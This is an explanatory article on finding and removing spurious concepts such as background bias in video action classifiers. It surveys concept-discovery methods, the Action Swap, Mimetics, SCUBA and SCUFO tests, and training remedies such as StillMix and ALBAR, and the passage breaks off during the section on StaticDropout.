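# Finding and removing spurious concepts in video models

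## What a spurious concept is and how a model is debugged with concepts

A video classifier is a program that labels what happens in a short video, such as "playing violin" or "ice skating". Developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled videos, adjusting it until its answers mostly match the labels. The resulting classifier can give the right answer for a wrong reason. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) gives the example of a video of a person playing the violin on a baseball field, for which a model may answer "playing baseball". If nearly all the training videos of baseball show a baseball field, a model that recognises the field labels them correctly even if it doesn't detect anyone throwing a ball. Its accuracy also looks fine on ordinary test videos, because baseball happens on baseball fields there too. Researchers use the term "background bias"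 for this reliance on the place instead of the action.

Concept-based debugging is a set of methods for finding and removing faults of this kind. An investigator splits the model's internal activity into parts that a person can recognise, measures how much each part affects the answer, and looks for parts that affect it but should not. Most of these methods began with still images. There is less work on video, and it is more recent.

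### Layers, features and concepts

Each layer of a neural network computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced, and these intermediate numbers are the model's features. In a video model, the features of one layer form a block that holds a list of numbers for every small patch of the picture at every time step. Each position in that list is a channel. Many recent video models are transformers, whose layers also contain attention heads, parallel units that each determine which patches and moments to combine. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) notes that different heads tend to capture different information, which makes it useful to examine heads individually. The last layer turns the features into one score per label, and the model's answer is the label with the highest score. Splitting the network at a chosen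 layer gives a lower part $g$, which turns the input $x$ into features, and an upper part $h$, which turns those features into scores, so the whole model is $f(x) = h(g(x))$.

A concept is a recurring pattern in the features that a person can recognise, such as a hand, a container or a lawn. It seldom corresponds to a single channel, because a pattern can spread over many channels and one channel can respond to several unrelated things. Most methods therefore represent a concept as a direction in the space of features or as a cluster of image regions with similar features. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) say that a precise definition is hard and list three properties instead. Each example of a concept should mean something to a person on its own, the examples should resemble each other more than they resemble examples of other concepts,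 and the concept should matter to the prediction. The third property is better left out of the definition, because a pattern can be present in the features without affecting the prediction.

Concept importance is a score for how much a model's prediction or accuracy depends on a concept. The most direct way to measure it is masking: set the features that belong to the concept to zero and see what the model does without them. If $B$ is a mask with the value 1 wherever the concept sits and 0 everywhere else, the masked prediction is

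$$\hat{y} = h\big(g(x) \odot (1 - B)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If masking the baseball field makes the model fail on baseball videos, the field was important to it.

A spurious concept goes with the label in the training data but is not what the label means, so that relying on it fails when the two come apart. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, put the matter formally. Every example has a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, here the action and the place, and each combination $(y, a)$ forms a group: baseball on a field, violin on a field, violin in a concert hall. Standard training minimises the average error over all examples,

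$$L_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong one prediction is. The attribute appears nowhere in this formula. If it goes closely with the label and is easier to learn than the real thing, the training procedure will favour it, and a lawn is easier to learn than a swing. A model that fails on every violinist on a baseball field loses almost nothing on average when the data contain almost none of them. The error on the worst group brings the failure out:

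$$L_{\text{wg}} = \max_{g=(y,a)} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y) \mid g\big].$$

In this formula, $g$ is a group, not the lower part of the network. The corresponding measure in everyday use is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious cue.

The concepts a model learns depend on its training protocol, which is everything its developers choose when making it: the data, the augmentation (altered copies of training examples), the objective, the architecture and the schedule.

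### Present, used, wrong

"The model has a baseball-field concept" can mean that the concept is present in the features, that the model uses it, or that using it is a mistake. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, but writers often conflate them. Ghorbani and colleagues, for instance, call a concept important if the correct prediction requires it, and add that an object is necessary for recognising that object while the background colour is not. That is true of the task, but their method has to test whether it is true of a given model.

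Presence is the easiest to establish. Researchers train a simple classifier on the features to tell images that contain the concept from images that do not. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) did this layer by layer in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their classifiers identified colours well at every layer, and objects and people better in the later layers. Such a result shows that the features contain information about the concept, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) warn in *CRAFT* that the concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones a model uses to classify.

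Showing that a model uses a concept requires intervening on the model or its input. Kim and colleagues built a test case with a known answer. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. In one version every caption matched its picture, so a network could have classified by the caption alone. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. For cabs, all four networks had relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the one whose captions had always been right. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of wrong captions in training, so the networks trained on more reliable captions had relied on them more. A perfect correlation in the training data therefore does not show which cue a model uses, and one network can use a cue for one label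 and largely ignore it for another.

Measuring a model cannot determine whether its use of a concept is wrong. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024) found in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, after a first reading of 65 papers, that machine-learning researchers seldom apply that test. The test would also label some useful correlations spurious. For example, the brightness of the night and the range of the tide both depend on the phase of the moon, so brightness would predict the tide fairly well even though neither causes the other.

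Bell and Wang find four other reasons researchers object to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it will not hold on new data, a person would not use it, or it does harm. All four apply to a much-cited model for detecting pneumonia. The model had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token is irrelevant to the lungs, its link with the disease may not hold at another hospital, a doctor would disregard it, and a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient.

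The tests of human-likeness and new data give different results for the baseball field. People do guess actions from places, so relying on the field is human-like, but it fails on new data, as the violinist example shows. The background also carries useful information, since ordinary accuracy fell sharply when Zhou and colleagues cut it out of the videos. Somebody therefore has to decide what the classifier is for before calling the concept wrong. Recognising and naming a concept also takes human judgement, but only about what a pattern shows, whereas calling it wrong requires a judgement about the task.

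Kim and colleagues report a case in which a specialist made that judgement. A model graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease on a scale from 0 to 4, and often graded mild cases one step too high. In their analysis, a type of aneurysm that is diagnostic of a more severe grade scored high for the mild grade. The specialist wanted the model to give this sign less weight for mild cases. The aneurysms are a real symptom of the disease, so a general list of suspicious cues would not have included them.

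### Where the concepts come from

Heatmaps, the older tool, colour the pixels that most influenced a prediction. They show where those pixels are but not what the model recognises there, and people have trouble interpreting them. When Kim and colleagues showed 50 people heatmaps from the caption experiment, they correctly identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Concept methods try to show what the model recognises, using concepts that are either defined by examples a person provides or found by searching the model's features.

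TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, is the method of Kim and colleagues and works from examples. To ask whether stripes matter to "zebra", a user collects some pictures of striped things (30 were enough in one of their experiments) and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their features at one layer, and the direction at right angles to its boundary, $v_C$, stands for the concept $C$. The method then computes, for each zebra picture, whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for the label $k$, "zebra":

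$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(g(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some direction, so the user repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discards the concept unless its scores differ reliably from one half. Tests with this method confirmed that the networks examined were sensitive to red for fire engines, and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron". The method has two limits for debugging. The score counts only the sign of the effect, so a concept with a slight positive effect on every picture scores as high as one that decides the answer. Users can also test only the concepts they have thought of.

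Unsupervised discovery removes the need to guess which concepts to test. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, names two prominent families of such methods, clustering and matrix factorisation. ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), from Ghorbani and colleagues, is a clustering method. It takes about 50 images of one class, cuts each into segments at three resolutions to catch textures, parts and whole objects, passes every segment through the network, and groups the segments whose features are close together. It then drops the outliers and ranks the groups by their TCAV scores. For "basketball", the top concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training images checked, 48 contained a jersey. Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted examples of each class's top four concepts at random places on a blank canvas. For 20 of the 100 classes they examined,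 the network still gave the right label to more than 80% of these collages. This is better evidence than the ranking alone that the network uses these concepts, though the collages are unlike anything in its training data.

CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, factorises. It cuts random crops from images, collects their features in a table $A$ with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller tables without negative entries whose product comes close to it:

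$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert^2.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept every crop contains, so one crop can contain several concepts at once, which ACE's clusters do not allow. CRAFT measures a concept's importance with Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis and measure how much of the variation in an output comes from one input. It uses them because the gradients behind TCAV are noisy far from the output. CRAFT gathers the images that the model assigned to a class, including the wrong ones, which is especially important for debugging because a selection of correct answers would hide the failures. In one failure, a network labelled an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling, and the network had apparently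 treated the astronaut's suit as ski pants.

Video makes it harder both to test a model against labelled concepts and to discover concepts. Labelling would require somebody to mark concepts frame by frame and pixel by pixel, and nobody has a list of what to mark. In his dissertation, *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time*, Kowal (2025) points out that such a list would need everything that exists in still images, plus motion, flicker, objects moving in a given direction, colours that change as they flicker, and more. As of August 2025, he knew of no method that tested video models against a large labelled set of concepts. Discovery is harder because a region of a video extends through time as well as across the picture, so there are many more candidates. Kowal and colleagues say that a video has exponentially more possible segments than an image. Some concepts also exist only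 over time. For example, a single frame can't show whether an object is moving left or right, so a method that crops frames one at a time cannot find that difference.

### The debugging loop

With the three claims kept apart, debugging becomes a loop of five steps.

1. Discover the concepts in the model's features, or supply examples of the ones under suspicion. For the violin video this might yield a player's hands, a bow, a lawn and a crowd.
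2. Rank them by importance, by masking or by another score. If the lawn comes out above the hands, the model has a use for it.
3. Judge which of the important concepts the task permits. A person does this, ideally one who knows the subject and what the model is for.
4. Change the model or its training. One can edit the features of the finished model, retrain it, or replace it with a model from another training protocol. Ye and colleagues sort the known remedies for spurious correlations mainly into changes to the data, to the representation and to the learning strategy.
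5. Test on data where cue and label come apart, such as videos that show a person against the background of some other action. If the model still fails there, the loop starts again.

The last step needs as much care as the others, because ordinary test data usually share the training data's correlations, and even purpose-built tests can be flawed. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025) found in *ALBAR* that an existing test for bias in action recognition, built on the UCF101 video collection, leaked background information, so a model could score well by using the kind of shortcut the test was meant to expose.

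Each of the following cases covers some of these steps. Work on background bias starts with a cue researchers already suspected and goes straight to changing and testing the model, whereas work on concept discovery in video transformers focuses on finding and ranking concepts.

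## Background bias in action recognition, and training methods against it

Background bias is the best documented spurious concept in video, partly because researchers can test for it without examining the model's internals. They change the background or remove the person, and record how the model's answer changes. Most of these experiments use Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips in 400 action classes, with about 240,000 training clips.

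Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, covered the people in Kinetics clips with grey boxes. A network trained on normal clips labelled 74.5% of normal test clips correctly, and 38.7% when the boxes hid everyone. Another network, trained only on clips with the people covered, reached 65.7% on normal clips, so places and objects are enough to label most Kinetics clips. This second network was even more accurate than the first on a few classes, including "driving tractor" (76.6% against 68.1%) and "playing basketball" (74% against 66%). The first network's 38.7% on covered clips gives an idea of how much it relies on places and objects.

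Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, put a number on the data's part in this. They took a network trained only to recognise types of places, fitted a simple action classifier to its features, and compared the accuracy $M_{\text{scene}}$ with that of guessing, $M_{\text{rand}}$:

$$B_{\text{scene}} = \log\frac{M_{\text{scene}}}{M_{\text{rand}}}.$$

A score of zero means knowing the place doesn't help predict the action. On UCF101, which has 101 action classes, predictions from place features were 59.7% accurate, compared with 1% for guessing, for a score of 4.09. *RESOUND* (2018), by Yingwei Li, Yi Li and Nuno Vasconcelos, introduced both this measure and Diving48, a dataset built to contain fewer such cues. Diving48 has over 18,000 clips of competitive dives in 48 classes, all in similar surroundings, and scores 1.26.

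### Putting the person in the wrong place

Covering the person shows that a model can use the background, but not which cue prevails when person and place disagree. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, built a test for this called HAT, the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit. Its main part, Action Swap, combines two clips automatically:

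1. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to people in a clip of action $a$, and the program cuts them out.
2. The program picks another action class $b$ at random.
3. It picks a clip of that class.
4. It deletes the people from this clip and fills the holes with plausible background.
5. It pastes the people from the clip of $a$ onto the emptied clip of $b$.

Chung and colleagues kept only clips in which people cover between 5% and 50% of every frame. This left 5,631 of the 19,877 Kinetics validation clips, and they gave each one three different backgrounds. Two scores summarise a model's answers $\hat{y}_i$ on $N$ swapped clips:

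$$\text{SHAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = a_i], \qquad \text{SBErr} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = b_i].$$

SHAcc, or Swap Human Accuracy, is the share of clips for which the model predicts the person's action. SBErr, or Swap Background Error, is the share for which it predicts the background's action. The two need not add up to 100%, because the model can also predict a third action.

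Across 74 published models, SHAcc averaged 16.8% and SBErr 29.5%. Cut-and-paste clips look odd, so the editing might cause part of the failure. As a control, Chung and colleagues pasted people onto backgrounds from other clips of the same action. The SlowOnly network, a standard video classifier, labelled 68.2% of these clips correctly, but only 17.5% of the clips with random backgrounds. Both sets were edited the same way, so the mismatch between person and place must account for most of the drop.

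HAT counts any object the person handles as part of the background. When a person drinking coffee is cut out of a clip, the mug stays behind with the scene. Some of the errors that SBErr counts therefore come from reliance on objects rather than places. The action also becomes harder to recognise without the mug, because the person appears to be miming with empty hands.

Mimetics, a test set by Weinzaepfel and Rogez, consists of 713 real, unedited clips in which people mime actions from 50 Kinetics classes, often without the usual object or place. In one, a mime artist plays an imaginary violin. In another, footballers on a pitch act out bowling with a football, which a network labelled "shooting goal (soccer)". The clips are for testing only, since people recognise mimed actions without having trained on mimes. Chung and colleagues found a strong correlation between models' SHAcc and their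 accuracy on Mimetics, which suggests that models rank in much the same order on the synthetic clips as on real ones.

### Captioned images, language models and prompts

Zhou and colleagues applied both tests to Slow-Only and two newer models, CLIP and SigLIP2, which learn from captioned images and label a picture by finding the text that fits it best. CLIP and SigLIP2 take a single image, here the middle frame, so they could not use motion. With all 400 labels to choose from, Slow-Only had an SHAcc of 11.71% and an SBErr of 26.24%. The respective figures were 4.32% and 15.07% for CLIP, and 4.06% and 20.01% for SigLIP2. On Mimetics, none of the three models got more than 6.31% right.

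They also tested InternVL3, a language model that accepts video frames, with a multiple-choice question. The options were the person's action, the background's action and three random wrong ones. To make the results comparable, the other models also chose from five options.

| Model, five options | SHAcc | SBErr | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.81% | 55.41% | 57.64% |
| CLIP | 29.25% | 53.66% | 46.84% |
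| SigLIP2 | 25.46% | 58.91% | 48.95% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.29% | 48.84% | 62.83% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.73% | 48.39% | 66.61% |

InternVL3 relied on the background less than the others, but even the larger version chose the background's action more often than the person's. Across the InternVL3 family, SHAcc rose with model size while SBErr hardly changed, an exception to Zhou and colleagues' own description of one score falling as the other rises. Chung and colleagues had similarly found that pretraining one large network on a big outside video collection raised its SHAcc from 19.51% to 25.25%, while its SBErr also rose slightly, from 30.76% to 32.07%. In both cases, the extra correct answers replaced other mistakes, not background errors.

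Giving InternVL3 more frames improved both scores, as expected if motion helps the model recognise the person's action. The number of frames used in training seems to matter much less. Chung and colleagues tested models on clips with the people removed. Versions of one network trained with 8, 5 and 3 frames kept 67.9%, 68.3% and 69.4% of their normal accuracy. The share rose as the number of frames fell, as expected, but only by 1.5 percentage points.

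The averages hide large differences between classes. When the background came from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP gave that label to 89.09% of the clips and recognised the person's action in 3.64%. SBErr was also high for "decorating the christmas tree" (75.38%), "cutting pineapple" (70.37%), "ice skating" (69.39%) and "cleaning toilet" (68.09%). It was zero for "dancing ballet", "playing clarinet" and "washing feet". Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern by how distinctive the background is: a clarinettist may play in a concert hall or outdoors, but a toilet is always present in "cleaning toilet". Several of the worst cases involve an object that HAT leaves in the picture. SBErr does not distinguish these objects from scenery, although a pineapple on a chopping board is closer to the meaning of "cutting pineapple" than an ice rink is to the movement of skating.

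Developers can't always retrain a large language model, so Zhou and colleagues tried changing the prompt. With a neutral question, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had an SHAcc of 39.14% and an SBErr of 51.40%. Instructing it to consider only the person raised SHAcc to 40.92% and lowered SBErr to 46.99%. They then had a second model, GPT-4.1, write 20 prompts in a row, giving it each prompt's scores as feedback before it wrote the next. The best prompt raised SHAcc to 46.70% and lowered SBErr to 41.55%, so the model still answered with the background's action in about two out of five clips. Later prompts were not reliably better than earlier ones, and near-paraphrases gave quite different results. One that also told the model to judge by the person's actions and not to use the background lowered SBErr only to 50.26%. The gain seems to depend on the exact wording as much as on the instruction.

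### Removing scene information from the features

Prompting does not change the model itself, but developers can change what a network learns by altering its training clips, input or loss (the error that training reduces). They can also give some samples more weight, or suppress static features inside the network, as StaticDropout does.

Choi and colleagues changed the loss. Kinetics has no labels for places, so they first ran a ready-made place classifier over the clips and used its output as scene labels. Training then involved three parts: the lower network $g$, which produces features, the action classifier $h$, and a scene classifier $s$ that tries to recognise the place from the same features. The objective sets them against each other:

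$$\min_{g,h}\;\max_{s}\;\; L_{\text{action}}(g,h) - \lambda\, L_{\text{scene}}(g,s).$$

Adversarial training adjusts the scene classifier to lower its error, $L_{\text{scene}}$, and adjusts the lower network's features to raise that error while keeping them useful for recognizing the action. The weight $\lambda$, here 0.5, sets how much the scene term counts.

The training also used clips in which people found by a person detector were painted over. On these clips, the network was trained to maximise the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ of its prediction $p$, which pushes it to spread probability evenly over all labels. For example, if nobody is visible in the pool, the model should not be confident that the action is swimming.

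The scene classifier recognised the place 29.7% of the time without the extra losses and 2.9% of the time with them, compared with 0.3% for guessing. Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on three other collections. The extra losses raised accuracy from 53.6% to 56.7% on HMDB51, a set of 51 everyday actions, from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF101, and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48. The relative improvement tended to be larger where the place reveals less about the action, with a correlation of −0.896 between improvement and scene bias across seven test splits from the three collections. On HMDB51, most of the gain came from the scene loss, which reached 56.2% alone, compared with 55.1% for the entropy loss alone.

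The scene classifier's fall to 2.9% is evidence about whether the features still contain information about the place, but not direct evidence about whether the network uses it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, later tested the method on clips with replaced backgrounds, where it did little to help. With a small video transformer on HMDB51, accuracy on such clips was 43.93% without any remedy and 40.02% with the method of Choi and colleagues. Li and colleagues used a different network and adapted the training, so this isn't a failed replication, but it does mean that a method can make the place hard to read from one network's features and still fail to help another network when the place changes.

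### Segmented people and swapped backgrounds

The simplest remedy for background bias is to delete the background. Zhou and colleagues tried this and several less drastic changes on the 50 Kinetics classes that Mimetics covers. This set, which they call Kinetics-50, has 24,668 training clips. They trained every model from scratch.

Their Segmented model receives only the most clearly visible person in the clip. A detector finds that person, a segmentation model follows them through the clip, and the program sets all other pixels to zero. On a version of Action Swap with the same 50 classes, SBErr fell from 23.42% for the unmodified Slow-Only to 2.09%. A model that picked one of 50 labels at random would give the background's label 2% of the time, so the background had stopped influencing the answer. SHAcc rose from 9.62% to 23.34%. But accuracy on normal Kinetics-50 clips fell from 49.93%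 to 23.46%.

The other designs keep the full picture and add the segmented one. In the two-branch models, each version of the clip passes through its own early layers, and the network then merges the features, either by adding them (Sum) or by placing their channels side by side (Stack). In the Weighted-Focus model, a small extra network computes a number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 and rescales the features with it. If $M$ is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere, the scaling is

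$$M_{\text{weighted}} = (1+\alpha)\,M + (1-\alpha)\,(1-M).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the person's features double and the background's disappear, and at $\alpha = -1$ the reverse happens. All three designs improved normal accuracy, to between 51.5% and 52.2%, and lowered SBErr to about 20%. They were the only changes in these experiments that improved every score, but the improvements were small, and background errors still outnumbered correct answers about the person.

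Zhou and colleagues then doubled the training set. They cut the person out of every clip, pasted the cut-out onto a random photograph of an unrelated place, and added the new clips to the originals. The figures show each model before and after this addition.

| Model | SBErr | Kinetics-50 accuracy | SHAcc | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 23.42% → 14.41% | 49.94% → 46.56% | 9.62% → 14.73% | 6.87% → 10.24% |
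| Segmented | 2.09% → 2.17% | 23.46% → 23.26% | 23.34% → 21.89% | 9.54% → 9.82% |
| Two-branch, Sum | 20.36% → 7.65% | 52.16% → 39.72% | 12.76% → 24.27% | 7.85% → 9.12% |
| Two-branch, Stack | 19.80% → 8.57% | 51.51% → 42.98% | 12.80% → 23.18% | 8.27% → 10.94% |
| Weighted-Focus | 19.64% → 1.85% | 52.03% → 23.86% | 12.76% → 22.54% | 7.85% → 10.10% |

The trade-off is clearest in the Weighted-Focus model. Its background errors (SBErr) fell from 19.64% to 1.85%, but its accuracy on normal clips also fell, from 52.03% to 23.86%. Its scores after the change are almost the same as the Segmented model's, so the extra network had probably learned to scale the background down to nearly nothing. SHAcc rose by only 10 points while SBErr fell by about 18, so in nearly half of the cases where the model avoided a background error, it still got the action wrong.

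The results on Mimetics are less impressive than those on Action Swap. Both the swapped training clips and the Action Swap test clips show people pasted onto other backgrounds, so some of the rise in SHAcc may come from training on such clips. On the real clips of Mimetics, the plain Slow-Only trained with swapped data reached 10.24% and Weighted-Focus 10.10%, a difference of one clip. Normal accuracy fell by three points for Slow-Only and by 28 points for Weighted-Focus.

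### When the background is legitimate evidence

Zhou and colleagues justify the two-branch design with the example of swimming, which is hard to tell from similar movements without the water, so a model that ignores the water loses useful information. Weinzaepfel and Rogez also consider context useful but not sufficient for understanding an action. Whether the background is good evidence depends on how often the place and the action occur together in the videos the model will be used on.

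The table allows a rough calculation. Suppose a share $q$ of the clips a model will meet show an action in an unrelated place, and that its accuracy on them equals its SHAcc. Its overall accuracy is then

$$A(q) = (1-q)\,A_{\text{normal}} + q\,\text{SHAcc}.$$

Training on swapped data lowers normal accuracy and raises SHAcc. It improves average accuracy only if $q$, the share of clips that show an action out of place, exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. For the Weighted-Focus model, the loss is 28.17 points and the gain is 9.78, so $q$ would have to exceed 74%. The threshold is about 45% for the Stack model and 40% for Slow-Only. Few video collections have that many such clips, so all these models would usually have higher average accuracy if they used the background.

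However, average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Fioresi and colleagues mention assisted living and autonomous vehicles as applications where background bias can do harm. In such uses, the unusual combination of person and place may be the one that matters. For example, a system that detects falls must also detect them in a room where people normally exercise. If a mistake on an out-of-place clip counts ten times as much as one on a normal clip, the threshold for Slow-Only drops from 40% to about 6%. Someone has to choose these weights, because the test scores measure only the losses and gains.

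The same reasoning explains why Choi and colleagues saw the smallest benefit on UCF101. Its test clips have the same link between place and action as its training clips, so a model loses little by relying on the place. On Diving48, features that describe the place are useless because every clip shows much the same setting.

### Clothing, equipment and other static cues on the person

Removing the background leaves everything the person wears or carries. Li and colleagues give as examples swimsuits for swimming, helmets for cycling and bows for archery. People can swim without a swimsuit, or hold a bow without shooting, so these are spurious concepts in the same sense as the baseball field. They are also static, like the field, so a single frame can show them.

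Li and colleagues built two tests to separate the cues. SCUBA, for static cues in the background, puts the moving person on a new still background, which can be a photograph of a place, a computer-generated picture or a pattern of wavy stripes. High accuracy on this test is good, because the model can't rely on the original background. SCUFO, for static cues in the foreground, repeats one frame of a SCUBA clip so that nothing moves. High accuracy here is bad, because the model can only be using the person's static appearance. A third score, contrasted accuracy, is the share of clips that the model labels correctly when moving and wrongly when frozen. To check that the edited clips were still recognisable, the researchers asked online workers whether the moving parts showed the labelled action. A majority said yes for 86.33% of the SCUBA clips made from HMDB51.

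The tests exposed a fault in earlier remedies. During training, ActorCutMix and FAME cut out people or moving regions and paste them onto other backgrounds, much as Zhou and colleagues later did. On HMDB51, FAME raised SCUBA accuracy from 43.93% to 51.40%, but it also raised SCUFO accuracy from 20.46% to 26.92%. The network relied less on the background and more on the person's static appearance, because in the swapped clips the background no longer predicts the label but clothing such as a swimsuit still does. Zhou and colleagues' segmented and swapped models may have the same fault, and Action Swap would not reveal it, because the pasted person keeps their clothes.

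Li and colleagues proposed StillMix, a remedy that doesn't require locating the misleading cue in the frame. It works in three steps.

1. Train a separate network to predict the action from single frames. It sees no motion, so it can learn only static cues.
2. Collect the frames for which this network is most confident. These are the frames whose static content goes most closely with some action.
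3. During training of the main network, blend such a frame $z$ into every frame $x_t$ of a clip, usually one of a different action, and keep the clip's own label:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda)\,z, \qquad \tilde{y} = y.$$

The blended frame might contain a swimming pool or a swimsuit while the label is "climbing stairs". Over many such clips, static cues stop predicting the label. Selecting frames in the second step helps, but perhaps less than expected. With one network on HMDB51, contrasted accuracy was 33.14% with the most confident frames, 31.21% with random frames and 29.17% with the least confident ones. Training the extra network adds about 8% to the training time.

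ALBAR, the method of Fioresi and colleagues, needs neither the extra network nor blended clips. For every training clip $x$ it makes a frozen copy $\bar{x}$ by repeating one frame. It trains the network to label the moving clip correctly and the frozen one not at all. With $p$ for the prediction on the moving clip and $\bar{p}$ for that on the frozen one, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(p, y) - \omega_1 L_{\text{CE}}(\bar{p}, y) + \omega_2 \sum_c \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c + \omega_3 \lVert \nabla_{\bar{x}} F(\bar{x}) \rVert_2 .$$

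$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification error and $F$ is the network. The minus sign means that the loss falls as the network's error on the frozen clip rises. The third term favours an even spread over all labels, as in the entropy loss of Choi and colleagues. The last term penalises features that react strongly to small changes in the frozen clip, which stabilises training.

Both groups used the same small video transformer and the same HMDB51 tests, so the results are comparable.

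| Training on HMDB51 | Normal accuracy | SCUBA (higher is better) | SCUFO (lower is better) | Contrasted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 73.92% | 43.93% | 20.46% | 27.84% |
| ActorCutMix | 74.05% | 46.79% | 22.07% | 28.12% |
| FAME | 73.79% | 51.40% | 26.92% | 29.66% |
| StillMix | 74.82% | 51.81% | 13.39% | 40.28% |
| ALBAR | 72.81% | 53.53% | 1.50% | 53.22% |
| ALBAR with StillMix | 74.31% | 54.24% | 1.35% | 53.68% |

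Normal accuracy varies by only two points in this table, while contrasted accuracy almost doubles, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the difference between these models. The remedies also reduce normal accuracy far less here than in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, but the conditions were easier. The networks had already trained on all of Kinetics, and HMDB51 shows each action in front of many different backgrounds, so a model loses less by ignoring the background. StillMix lowered accuracy on Kinetics itself only slightly, from 73.95% to 73.86%. On a set of real clips with rare scenes for each action, it raised accuracy from 60.17% to 62.49%, about the same gain as on the SCUBA clips made from Kinetics (41.74% to 44.10%).

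Contrasted accuracy can rise even when a network still learns static cues, as happened when Fioresi and colleagues removed parts of their loss. With only the reward for failing on frozen clips, SCUFO accuracy dropped to exactly zero and contrasted accuracy rose from 27.84% to 42.29%, but SCUBA accuracy fell slightly, from 43.93% to 42.29%. The network used the static cues to find the right label for a frozen clip and then confidently gave a wrong one. The entropy term is meant to prevent this, and with all three additions SCUBA accuracy rose by almost ten points.

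Background leaked into the UCF101 version of the test because Li and colleagues had cut people out with rectangular boxes, which left some snow around a skier, for example. Fioresi and colleagues replaced the boxes with tight outlines and checked every clip by hand. A network trained without any method against background bias had scored 42.31% on the SCUBA clips with boxes, and a similar one scored 18.78% on the corrected clips. Most of the apparent action recognition on the earlier test therefore came from background left inside the boxes. On the corrected test, StillMix reached 24.68%, ALBAR 26.25% and the two combined 31.17%, all with normal accuracy near 95%.

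Fioresi and colleagues also show how hard it is to see a foreground cue in a heatmap. Their unmodified network mislabelled a clip of a baseball throw, while the ALBAR network labelled it correctly. Both networks' heatmaps concentrated on the player. The baseball uniform may have misled the unmodified network, but a heatmap can't easily separate the uniform from the throw because they occupy the same pixels.

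ALBAR assumes that no static information should help, which Fioresi and colleagues list as a limitation. A frozen clip shows clothing and equipment, but also posture, which can be legitimate evidence of the action. An archer at full draw is recognisable in a photograph, yet both SCUFO and contrasted accuracy count that recognition as a fault. The training also may not stop a network from using static cues in moving clips, because it penalises their use only when nothing moves. A network could satisfy the loss and still use the background whenever it detects motion. The ALBAR network's accuracy falls from 72.81% on normal HMDB51 clips to 53.53% on SCUBA clips. Some of that drop may come from the editing of the clips, but some is probably background bias that the training did not remove.

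## Measuring static and dynamic information, and StaticDropout

Tests with swapped backgrounds or frozen clips can show that a model relies on static information, but not which of its features carry it. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022), Kowal, Siam and colleagues introduced a way to measure static and dynamic information in each channel of a video model. In a longer paper, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), they also used the measurement during training to decide which channels to switch off, a method they call StaticDropout.

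### Paired videos and the correlation score

Information is static if it is visible in a single frame, as colour and texture are, and dynamic if seeing it requires comparing several frames. Dynamic information includes motion, but also changes without motion, such as a light flashing in one place.

The measurement uses pairs of videos that share either static or dynamic information and differ in the other. For a dynamic pair, a program redraws the same video in two visual styles, which changes the colours, brightness and textures but keeps the movement. For a static pair, it keeps the style and shuffles the frames, which removes the movement but leaves the look of each frame unchanged. Kowal and colleagues chose a stylisation method that causes little flicker, since flicker would add dynamic information.

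Both videos of a pair then go through the trained model. At the chosen layer, the method averages each channel over the whole picture and all time steps, which leaves one number per channel and video. Let $z_1^F(i)$ and $z_2^F(i)$ be the numbers that channel $i$ gives for the two videos of a pair sharing the factor $F$, static or dynamic. The score is their correlation over all pairs in the dataset:

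$$s_F^i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(z_1^F(i),\, z_2^F(i)\big)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\big(z_1^F(i)\big)\,\mathrm{Var}\big(z_2^F(i)\big)}}.$$

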